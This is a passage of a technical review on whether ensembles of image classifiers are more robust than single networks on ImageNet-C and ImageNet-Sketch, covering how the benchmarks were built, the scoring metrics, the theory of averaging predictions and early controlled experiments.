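# Ensembles and single networks on corrupted images and sketches: the evidence from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch

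## The ensembles, the two test sets and the scores

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Much of the research on these networks uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, more than 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images held out for testing. A network that classifies the validation photographs well can still fail when the pictures change, for instance when sensor noise speckles the image, or when the network was trained only on photographs of teapots and is tested on a pencil drawing of one. Researchers call such a difference between training and test images a distribution shift.

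An ensemble averages the class probabilities of several trained networks, its members, into one prediction. On ordinary photographs, an ensemble tends to outperform its members. It is disputed whether an ensemble is also more robust to distribution shift than an equally accurate single network. Two test sets from 2019 bear on this question. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation photographs corrupted by a program at five levels of severity, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Both are still in use. For example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports results on both for CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions.

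### Training the members and averaging their predictions

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe that later work usually follows. Every member has the same architecture and trains on the entire training set. Only the random starting weights and the order of the images differ from member to member, and the members train in parallel without any exchange between them. The product is a deep ensemble. (The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training images. On ImageNet the three researchers left it out for want of computing power.)

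Neural network training can end in many different local optima, and a new random start is usually enough to reach a different one. Networks therefore have less need for bagging, a method used in older ensembles of decision trees, in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data. A resample of $N$ images, drawn with replacement from $N$, contains each image with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches 63% as $N$ grows, so each member would miss more than a third of the distinct images. Deep networks generally improve with more data, and bagging made the results worse in experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

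To classify an image $x$, the ensemble takes the plain average of the members' probabilities for each class $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{\theta_m}(y\mid x)$$

Here $M$ is the number of members and $\theta_m$ denotes the weights of member $m$. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average, and that average is its confidence in the prediction.

Averaging the members' probabilities can give a different answer from taking a vote. Suppose that two members each give a picture of a tabby cat a probability of 0.45 for "tabby" and 0.50 for "red fox", and a third gives 0.90 and 0.05. The fox wins the vote by two to one. But the averages are 0.60 for the tabby and 0.35 for the fox, so the ensemble is right, because the third member's large margin for the tabby outweighs the other two's small margins for the fox. Averaging can also make the ensemble wrong when the confident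 member is mistaken.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error of 22.2% on clean ImageNet photographs for one Inception network, 19.1% for an ensemble of five and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten. Going from one network to five removed 3.1 percentage points of error, and going from five to ten removed another 0.4. They recommend five members as the default. An ensemble of five has five times the parameters of one network and needs five times the computation for each prediction. Comparing it with one network of the same design therefore also compares a large system with a small one, so a careful experiment has to test a single network with greater capacity (more parameters or more computation) as well.

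The literature includes mixed and implicit ensembles as well as deep ensembles. A mixed ensemble combines members that differ in architecture, training method or training data. An implicit ensemble is a single network built or run to produce several predictions, which are then averaged. It uses fewer computing resources than separate networks, and its members may share most of their weights.

### Known classes and unknown classes

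The term "out-of-distribution" covers two different problems, which *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes. In the first, the test image has changed but still belongs to one of the classes the network can choose from, as with a blurred photograph of a bicycle when "bicycle" is a class. In the second, the image shows something outside those classes, so every answer the network can give is wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls the first covariate shift and the second semantic shift, and treats them as independent axes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift in the usual statistical way, as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same.

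ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch both test covariate shift. Every image in them belongs to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a network's accuracy is a meaningful measure on both.

Accuracy has no meaning for images of unknown classes, so the task is to detect them. In the formal version given by Xia and Bouganis (2022) in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, each image gets an uncertainty score $U(x)$ and is rejected if $U(x)\geq t$, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had run a test of this type by training ensembles only on ImageNet's dogs and then showing them images of other things. Larger ensembles were more uncertain about the non-dogs, which is desirable, but the test did not measure whether they could recognise dogs in foggy images.

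An ensemble can classify images more accurately than its members even when disagreement among those members is a poor detector of unknown classes. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks (a standard 50-layer architecture) on 200 ImageNet classes. The ensemble had a classification error of 16.3%, against an average of 19.0% for its members. Xia and Bouganis then used the ensemble's diversity, meaning how much its members' predictions on the same image differ, to detect unknown classes. On a set of nature photographs from iNaturalist, this detector had a false-positive rate of 90% at a true-positive rate of 95%. The entropy of a single network's prediction, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability across classes, had a false-positive rate of 59% at the same true-positive rate.

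### The construction of ImageNet-C

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of algorithmic corruption, grouped into four families, to the ImageNet validation photographs.

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks that bit errors can cause.
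- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly) and zoom (the camera moves rapidly towards the object).
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog, and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions in all. Each is applied to the same 50,000 photographs, giving 3.75 million test images. The damage may be hard to notice at severity 1 and can nearly destroy the picture at severity 5. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption randomly within a severity, so that each image has its own fog cloud, for example.

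They stored the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. The benchmark's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend the stored files over corruptions newly computed in memory, because only the stored files let everyone compare results on identical test images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C. The benchmark is meant to measure how well networks handle corruptions that were not in their training data, and a network trained on these types would look more robust than it is. Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. Ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring is allowed, and so are other distortions such as uniform noise. Anyone who does train on the test corruptions should say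 so clearly. For tuning a method, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four more types, one per family, separate from the main set: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

Ovadia and colleagues tested on 16 corruption types, including Gaussian blur, instead of the standard 15, for a total of 80 combinations of type and severity. Their averages are therefore not strictly comparable with averages over the standard set, although one extra type in 16 can shift them only a little.

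### The construction of ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method that discourages a network from relying on small patches of colour and texture. Sketches suit this test because they keep an object's outline and leave out most other detail. No earlier sketch collection matched ImageNet's list of classes, and the largest that they cite had 345 classes.

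To build ImageNet-Sketch, the researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, with the colour filter set to black and white, and took 100 images per class. They then deleted by hand irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes. The target was 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes contain several versions of the same drawing.

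Sources disagree on the size of ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues, their repository *ImageNet Sketch*, and *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) all give 50,000 images. *MoETTA* (2025) gives 50,889, as does the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, although the catalogue also describes the set as 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, which would make 50,000. The original results favour the larger count. Wang and colleagues report that AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012, classified 6,123 sketches correctly, with an accuracy of 12.04%, which implies roughly 50,860 images. The set was probably designed to have 50,000 images and ended up with 50,889, but the difference hardly affects accuracy.

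Unlike ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Sketch has no severity levels, so it gives one accuracy per model rather than a curve. Its images also have no clean originals. On ImageNet-C, a researcher can compare predictions on the same photograph before and after corruption and attribute any change to the corruption. Wang and colleagues gathered the sketches independently of the validation photographs, so a drop in accuracy on them reflects both the change in style and any other differences between the two collections.

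AlexNet classifies about 56% of the validation photographs correctly, but only 12% of the sketches. Wang and colleagues compared it with a version retuned with their method, and the results give an early hint about ensembles. Both networks were right on 5,025 sketches, AlexNet alone on another 1,098, and the retuned network alone on another 1,617. At least one of the two was therefore right on 7,740 of the 50,889 sketches, or 15.2%, while the better network managed 13.1% by itself. Wang and colleagues did not average the two networks, and averaging would not recover all 7,740 correct answers, but the gap shows that networks with similar scores can succeed on different sketches.

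### Corruption error

With 75 corruptions there has to be some way of arriving at one number. A plain average of the error rates would be the obvious choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich objected that some corruptions are much harder than others (fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does), and so they divided by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet. For a network $f$ and a corruption type $c$, let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that $f$ misclassifies at severity $s$. The corruption error is

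$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

For example, suppose a network's errors on fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% at the five severities, and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The errors sum to 250 for the network and 395 for AlexNet, so the network's corruption error on fog is 250/395, or 63.3%.

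A low corruption error can come about in two ways. The network may withstand fog well, or it may simply be good at classifying photographs and carry part of that advantage into the fog. To separate these, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error at every one of the five severities:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

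If the invented network has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet one of 43.5%, the numerator is 250 − 120 = 130 and the denominator is 395 − 217.5 = 177.5, so the relative corruption error is 73.2%. The relative mCE is the average of this error over the 15 corruption types.

The values for real networks in 2019 were sobering. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, far below AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE was 76.7%. Its relative mCE was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. The figures by corruption type, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, are these:

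| Family | Corruption | AlexNet, mean error over severities (%) | ResNet-50, corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 |
| Blur | Glass | 82.6 | 89 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 |
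| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6 | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7 | 77 |

Multiplying the two columns converts the scores to ordinary error rates. ResNet-50 misclassified about 71% of the images with Gaussian noise and about 32% of those with changed brightness. Averaged over all 15 corruption types, its error was roughly 61%, and AlexNet's was 79%. Corruption thus raised ResNet-50's error by about 37 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 35. A relative mCE near 100% means that ResNet-50, though more accurate on clean images, lost about as much accuracy under corruption as AlexNet did.

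The relative score is unstable when a corruption raises AlexNet's error only slightly, because that increase is the score's denominator. For example, JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative corruption error of 229% on it, compared with 134% by the ordinary measure.

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet came from better accuracy in general. The same could be true of ensembles. Researchers have since recast the question as one of effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts. The 2019 paper also includes a small experiment with averaging. Hendrycks and Dietterich cut ten crops from each image (the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images), passed all ten through one ResNet-50 and averaged the ten sets of probabilities.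 Accuracy rose, but mCE improved no more than accuracy did. This is weak evidence about ensembles, since all ten predictions come from the same weights and probably share the same mistakes.

However, robustness can improve even when clean accuracy doesn't. On a later ResNet-50 leaderboard, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, a network trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, has an mCE of 53.6% and a clean error of 24.2%. Its mCE is 23 points lower than that of the plain ResNet-50 of 2019, with almost the same clean error. The gain came from altering the training images, without an ensemble.

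### Accuracy and the scores for probabilities

Accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is the right one. It ignores confidence, so a correct answer at 51% counts as much as one at 99%, and all mistakes count equally. Three further scores evaluate the probabilities themselves, and lower is better for all three.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\log p(y^{*}\mid x)$, averaged over the test images, where $y^{*}$ is the correct class for image $x$. A probability of 0.6 for the correct class gives an NLL of 0.51, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 0.0001 gives 9.2. Ovadia and colleagues note that the NLL can give too much weight to very small probabilities, so a few images for which the model gives the correct class almost no probability may dominate the average.

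The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p(y=k\mid x)-t_k\right)^2$$

$K$ is the number of classes, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Brier score has the opposite weakness to the NLL and barely reacts to differences among small probabilities. If a network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class, lowering the correct class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the NLL but raises the Brier score by only 2%. Brier scores on ImageNet look tiny because of the division by $K$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report 0.000317 for one network, 0.000280 for five and 0.000275 for ten. The corresponding NLLs are 0.959, 0.809 and 0.789.

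NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that no forecast can score better on average than the true probabilities. Both depend on accuracy and on how well-judged the confidence is, so an ensemble can improve either score just by being right more often.

Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the confidence. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To compute the ECE, a researcher sorts the $N$ test predictions into $S$ bins $B_s$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of images:

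$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

If half the predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. According to *VOLTA* (2026), both tools became popular for neural networks through *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found that calibration had worsened in modern networks even as their classification error fell.

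ECE does not measure whether a classifier's predictions are useful. A classifier that gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.1% for every picture is perfectly calibrated but worthless. Ovadia and colleagues point out that ECE is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and its value also depends on how the bins are chosen. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) guards against both problems by reporting its ImageNet-C results under several variants of ECE, as well as NLL and the Brier score.

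## Theory: when averaging predictions helps and when it cannot

On any image, an ensemble is mathematically guaranteed to have an NLL and Brier score at least as good as its members' average. But it can be less accurate than its average member, and the known conditions that rule this out become harder to satisfy as the test images differ more from the training photographs.

### The gain in NLL and the Brier score

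The NLL is a convex function of the probability that a network gives to the correct class, which means that a straight line between any two points on its curve never runs below the curve. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For members with probabilities $p_m$ for the correct class $y^{*}$, this gives

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y^{*}\mid x)\right)\leq\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_m(y^{*}\mid x)$$

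The left side is the ensemble's NLL and the right side is the members' mean NLL.

The Brier score is convex too, and here the size of the gain has an exact formula. Take a single class, with $t=1$ if it is the correct one and $t=0$ otherwise, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the members' probabilities for it. The mean squared distance of a set of numbers from a target equals the squared distance of their mean from the target, plus their variance:

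$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-t)^2=(\bar p-t)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

Summed over the classes, the left side is the members' mean Brier score, and the first term on the right is the ensemble's Brier score. The mean member score minus the ensemble score is therefore the variance of the members' predictions. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to interpret diversity, but its printed equation reverses the subtraction, which would make the variance negative. The paper also omits the division by the number of classes, as does the following example.

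Suppose an image belongs to class A and three members classify it:

| | A (correct) | B | C | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.511 |
| Member 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.140 | 1.609 |
| Member 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.380 | 0.693 |
| Mean of the three scores | | | | 0.593 | 0.938 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.167 | 0.509 | 0.836 |

The variances for the three classes are 0.0289, 0.0467 and 0.0089. They add up to 0.084, which is the difference between 0.593 and 0.509.

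Members 1 and 3 each have a better Brier score than the ensemble on this image. The guarantee compares the ensemble only with a member picked at random, not with the best member or with one larger network.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the image came from, so the guarantee holds for fog at severity 5 and for pencil drawings as much as for clean photographs. An ensemble that improves on its members' average NLL or Brier score on ImageNet-C is therefore not showing special robustness by that fact alone, and only the size of the improvement is informative.

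### Adding more members

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, extend the argument from one member to any number. The average of $K$ predictions is the average of $K$ smaller ensembles, each leaving out a different member. By Jensen's inequality again, the full ensemble scores at least as well as these smaller ones on average. If the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, adding a member never worsens the expected NLL or Brier score. Deep ensembles meet this condition because every member comes from the same training procedure with a new random seed.

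For the Brier score and independent members, the expected score of an ensemble of $M$ is

$$B_M=B_\infty+\frac{V}{M}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the predictions across random seeds and $B_\infty$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble. Going from one member to five removes 80% of $V$, and going from five to ten removes another 10%, so the first step should help eight times as much as the second. In the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the Brier score fell by 0.000037 and then by 0.000005, which agrees with the formula to within rounding.

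When a distribution shift such as a corruption makes the members' predictions vary more, it raises $V$, and averaging can remove that part of the added error. The shift may also push every member towards the same mistake, which raises $B_\infty$, and adding members cannot reduce that term.

This theory fits mixed ensembles less well. Removing a random member still makes the ensemble worse on average, even if the members are very different. But if some members are known in advance to be much better than others, Mattei and Garreau advise a weighted average instead of a plain one.

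### Why accuracy can fall

A majority vote can be less accurate than every member of the ensemble. For example, three members might classify 300 images so that only member 1 is right on the first hundred, only member 2 on the next hundred, and only member 3 on the last hundred. Each member then has an accuracy of 33%. If the two mistaken members choose the same wrong class on every image, the majority vote has an accuracy of 0%.

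Averaging probabilities gives the same result if the members are equally confident. If each member puts 0.8 on the class it chooses and 0.2 on the other of the two classes, the correct class averages 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. The ensemble is then wrong on every image, but its Brier score is 0.72, better than the 0.88 of the average member. It is less confident in the wrong class than the two mistaken members are.

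A majority vote's error rate can be at most twice the average error rate of its members, because the vote can fail only on images where at least half of them are wrong. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that ensembles can come arbitrarily close to this limit. To put numbers on one of its constructions, suppose 51% of the members fail on the same 10% of the images, and the other 49% never fail. The average error is then 5.1%, but the vote is wrong on 10% of the images.

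Larger ensembles make this pattern sharper. The limiting prediction for an image is the average over all the members that training could produce. Mattei and Garreau prove, under some regularity conditions, that once an ensemble is large enough, adding members makes a correct answer more likely if the limiting prediction favours the correct class and less likely if it favours a wrong one. They illustrate this with a small network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on the images where the limiting prediction was right and fell on the others, with no clear trend overall. The NLL improved in both groups.

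The idea that combining predictions can improve accuracy goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If five independent members choose between two classes and each has a 60% chance of being right on an image, the majority is right 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if each member has only a 40% chance.

With 1,000 classes, the correct class can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many classes. For example, suppose 30% of all possible members would classify a frosted photograph of a teapot correctly. If the other 70% split evenly over seven wrong classes, a large ensemble will almost always answer "teapot". If they all choose "vase", the ensemble will almost never be right, although a single member would be right 30% of the time.

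On clean photographs, most members are usually right, so averaging rarely hurts. A strong corruption lowers the share of correct votes and brings more images close to the point where the ensemble's answer flips. Whether averaging helps with these images depends on how similar the members' mistakes are. It can still help a lot if noise confuses each member differently. But if the members tend to mistake the damaged picture for the same wrong object, averaging overrides their occasional correct answers. A sketch can also cause shared mistakes, because it removes the colour and texture that all the members learned to rely on.

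### Disagreement relative to error

Theisen and colleagues give a condition, which they call competence, under which majority voting cannot increase the error. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a randomly chosen image. The ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$P\left(W\in[t,1/2)\right)\geq P\left(W\in[1/2,1-t]\right)$$

Roughly, the condition requires images that a minority of the members get wrong to be at least as common as images that a similarly sized majority get wrong. At $t=0$, it requires at least half of all images to be ones that most members get right.

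This part of the condition fails under a sufficiently strong shift. If fewer than half the members are wrong on half the images, and all of them are wrong on the rest, the average error is still below 75%. An ensemble whose average error is 75% or more therefore cannot be competent. AlexNet misclassifies 88% of ImageNet-Sketch, so an ensemble of networks that weak fails the condition. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 71% of the images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, so its error probably exceeds 75% at the highest ones. The theorem doesn't apply to an ensemble that fails the condition, but voting doesn't necessarily hurt, since the correct class can still win when the wrong votes are scattered.

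Theisen and colleagues checked whether competence holds for real ensembles. It held for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), on CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set), and on some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It failed slightly on two language tasks. They did not test ImageNet-C or ImageNet-Sketch, where the average error can be much higher.

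Competence only rules out harm. To predict the size of the benefit, Theisen and colleagues use two ratios. The ensemble improvement rate (EIR) is the fraction of the average member's error that voting removes. The disagreement-error ratio (DER) is the share of images on which two randomly drawn members choose different classes, divided by the average error. For a competent ensemble and $K$ classes,

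$$\mathrm{DER}\geq\mathrm{EIR}\geq\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\mathrm{DER}-\frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The ratio matters because a shift can increase disagreement and error together. Suppose members have 20% error and disagree on 16% of clean images, and after corruption they have 80% error and disagree on 40%. Disagreement has more than doubled, but the DER has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, so voting can remove at most 50% of the error, down from 80%.

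The lower bound is of little use for ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, it guarantees an improvement only if the DER exceeds about 1.5. Networks with a 24% error rate would have to disagree on more than 36% of the photographs to meet this condition. Once the average error passes two thirds, no networks can meet it, because disagreement cannot exceed 100%. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an improvement on the hardest corruptions or for weak networks on sketches.

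The DER is a better empirical guide than its bound. In six of eight experimental settings, the DER's correlation with the actual improvement was at least 0.96. Theisen and colleagues also found that networks that fit their training images perfectly tend to have a low DER and gain less from voting than others do. However, they studied voting rather than averaging probabilities.

In a follow-up, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, relax the competence condition to deal with ties and derive a tighter bound. With $\bar L$ for the average error and $D$ for disagreement, it is

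$$L_{\mathrm{vote}}\leq\eta\left[(1+\varepsilon)\bar L-\tfrac{1}{2}D\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ accounts for pairs of members that are both wrong but choose different classes. The factor $\eta$, which they call polarization, is the share of images on which more than half the members are wrong, divided by the mean of $W^2$. They conjecture that $\eta$ stays below 4/3 for independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly. Most of their measurements, including those on CIFAR-10.1, are consistent with this.

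This bound also stops being informative at high error rates. In the invented example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 on the clean images and 0.125 on the corrupted ones, and let $\eta$ be 4/3. The bound on the vote's error is then 18.7% for the clean images, slightly below the average member's 20%, and 93% for the corrupted images, against an average error of 80%. The bound counts an image as misclassified whenever more than half the members are wrong, even if their votes are split among several wrong classes and the correct class wins.

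Kim and colleagues also show that disagreement levels off roughly as $1-1/N$ for $N$ members, so they could estimate the error of a larger ensemble from only three members. The estimates were close to the measured errors on five test sets, all with ten classes. Only one of the five, CIFAR-10.1, is shifted, and the shift is mild.

### Shared shortcuts

How much ensemble members disagree on ordinary photographs does not determine how much they will disagree on altered ones. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds several predictors from one trained network by randomly disturbing a hidden layer and adjusting the next layer to compensate. These predictors agree on a calibration set but can still disagree on other inputs. Independently trained members may also have different weaknesses that clean images don't reveal, or they may all have learned the same shortcut, a feature that predicts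 the class in the training images but not outside them.

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, studies shortcuts in a small synthetic test. Each training image shows a handwritten digit in front of a photograph, and every digit has its own set of backgrounds, so a network can learn the backgrounds and ignore the digits. The test images pair these backgrounds with different digits from those in training. More backgrounds per digit make the shortcut harder to learn.

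| Backgrounds per digit | One network, accuracy (%) | Ensemble of eight, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5 | 42.1 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 88.4 |

With eight backgrounds, averaging reduced the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the digit from 26.9% to 16.3%. With very few backgrounds, that share was near 100%, and averaging did not reduce it. With 32 or more, single networks already had accuracy above 91%, so averaging could improve it only a little. Averaging helped most when the shortcut was strong enough to mislead some members on some images, but not all of them together.

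These figures come from networks trained with squared error, where the largest gain was 17.1 percentage points. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, the largest gain was 5.3 points. In another comparison, with 16 backgrounds per digit, one network with 369,000 parameters beat an ensemble of two smaller networks with 349,000 in total by about 25 points, but the uncertainty was large (95% interval from 7 to 43). Hidayat also excluded some runs of these larger architectures because they had not learned the training task properly.

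The experiment is too artificial to predict results on ImageNet-Sketch, but the same mechanism could apply there. Members of a deep ensemble rely on different cues only by chance, unless researchers train them to differ. If colour and texture are easy cues for every member, all members lose those cues when the input is a sketch.

### Ensembles compared with one larger model

Two theories are relevant to whether a larger or better-chosen single model could perform as well as an ensemble. Both concern models much simpler than an image classifier.

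*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) studies models that divide the input space into random cells and predict the average label of the training points in the test point's cell. A shift in the inputs can leave few training points near the test point, which makes the prediction erratic. An ensemble uses several random partitions, and their cells around the test point together contain more training points. With enough members, the ensemble learns at the best rate any method can guarantee for a class of severe shifts, and the analysis suggests that more severe shifts need more members.

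The proof assumes covariate shift, which ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch test, and that some training data lie near every test point. The second assumption is doubtful, because the ImageNet-C rules exclude the test corruptions from training, and few photographs resemble a black-and-white sketch. The theory also does not show that an ensemble is necessary, since a simpler single estimator, which averages the labels of all training points within a fixed radius, reaches the same rate.

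*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a more direct comparison. It analyses random-feature regressors, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. Each ensemble member has more features than there are training points and can fit the data exactly. Without regularisation, an infinite ensemble of these members makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. At finite sizes, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of parameters make similar predictions with high probability. The variance among members then measures how far a member's predictions typically are from those of the infinitely wide model, so it reflects the expected effect of adding capacity.

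This equality holds at every test point, so it holds under any distribution shift. But it applies to models with random features, and it may not carry over to real networks, which learn their features during training. Abe and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide, and both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10. The two systems' per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the larger network mostly helped on the same images as the ensemble. CIFAR-10.1 consists of ordinary photographs, though, and the two could still differ on corrupted images or sketches.

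### Lower confidence and calibration

Averaging also changes how confident the predictions are. Abe and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty by $U=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is small when one class has nearly all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' mean uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions. In the three-member example, the members' uncertainties are 0.54, 0.46 and 0.62, which average 0.54, and the ensemble's is 0.624. The difference is 0.084, the same variance that improved the Brier score.

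The probability of the top class falls as well. The three members have confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.6 on average, but the ensemble's confidence is 0.433 because member 2 has a different top class. An ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average of its members' confidences, and equals it when they all share a top class.

Averaging can improve calibration by lowering confidence when the members are overconfident, as single networks often are on corrupted images. It can harm calibration when the members are already well calibrated. Suppose the members have 80% confidence and 60% accuracy on corrupted images. If averaging lowers confidence to 70% and raises accuracy to 64%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6. Now suppose the members have 80% confidence and 80% accuracy on clean images. If averaging lowers confidence to 75% and raises accuracy to 84%, the ensemble classifies better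 but is underconfident by 9 points.

Averaging doesn't help when the members make the same mistake with the same confidence. If every member assigns "vase" a probability of 0.9 for the frosted teapot, the ensemble does too. Disagreement between members offers little extra warning in such cases, since Abe and colleagues found that it varies with the members' own uncertainty in nearly the same way on shifted images as on ordinary ones.

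## Controlled experiments on ImageNet-C: ensembles against single networks at each severity

Averaging the members' predictions always improves on their mean Brier score and NLL, so experiments are needed to measure how large the improvement is on corrupted photographs and whether accuracy also rises. On ImageNet-C, an ensemble of eight ResNet-50 networks is roughly 4.6 percentage points more accurate than a single ResNet-50, compared with 2.9 points on clean photographs. As a share of the single network's errors, however, the gain is smaller on corrupted images (8%) than on clean ones (12%). Calibration improves far more than accuracy. There is less evidence on which types of corruption ensembles help with most, and on whether one larger network would do as well.

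### The 2019 comparison of six methods

Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. For the ImageNet part they trained ResNet-50 networks for 90 epochs (passes through the training set). Random crops and mirror images were the only augmentation, so no network saw corrupted images in training. They then tested six systems on the clean validation photographs and on 80 corrupted versions of them:

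- a single plain network
- the same network with temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant fitted on clean held-out photographs (this changes how confident a prediction is, but never which class comes first)
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- dropout, in which one network classifies each image 128 times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and averages the results
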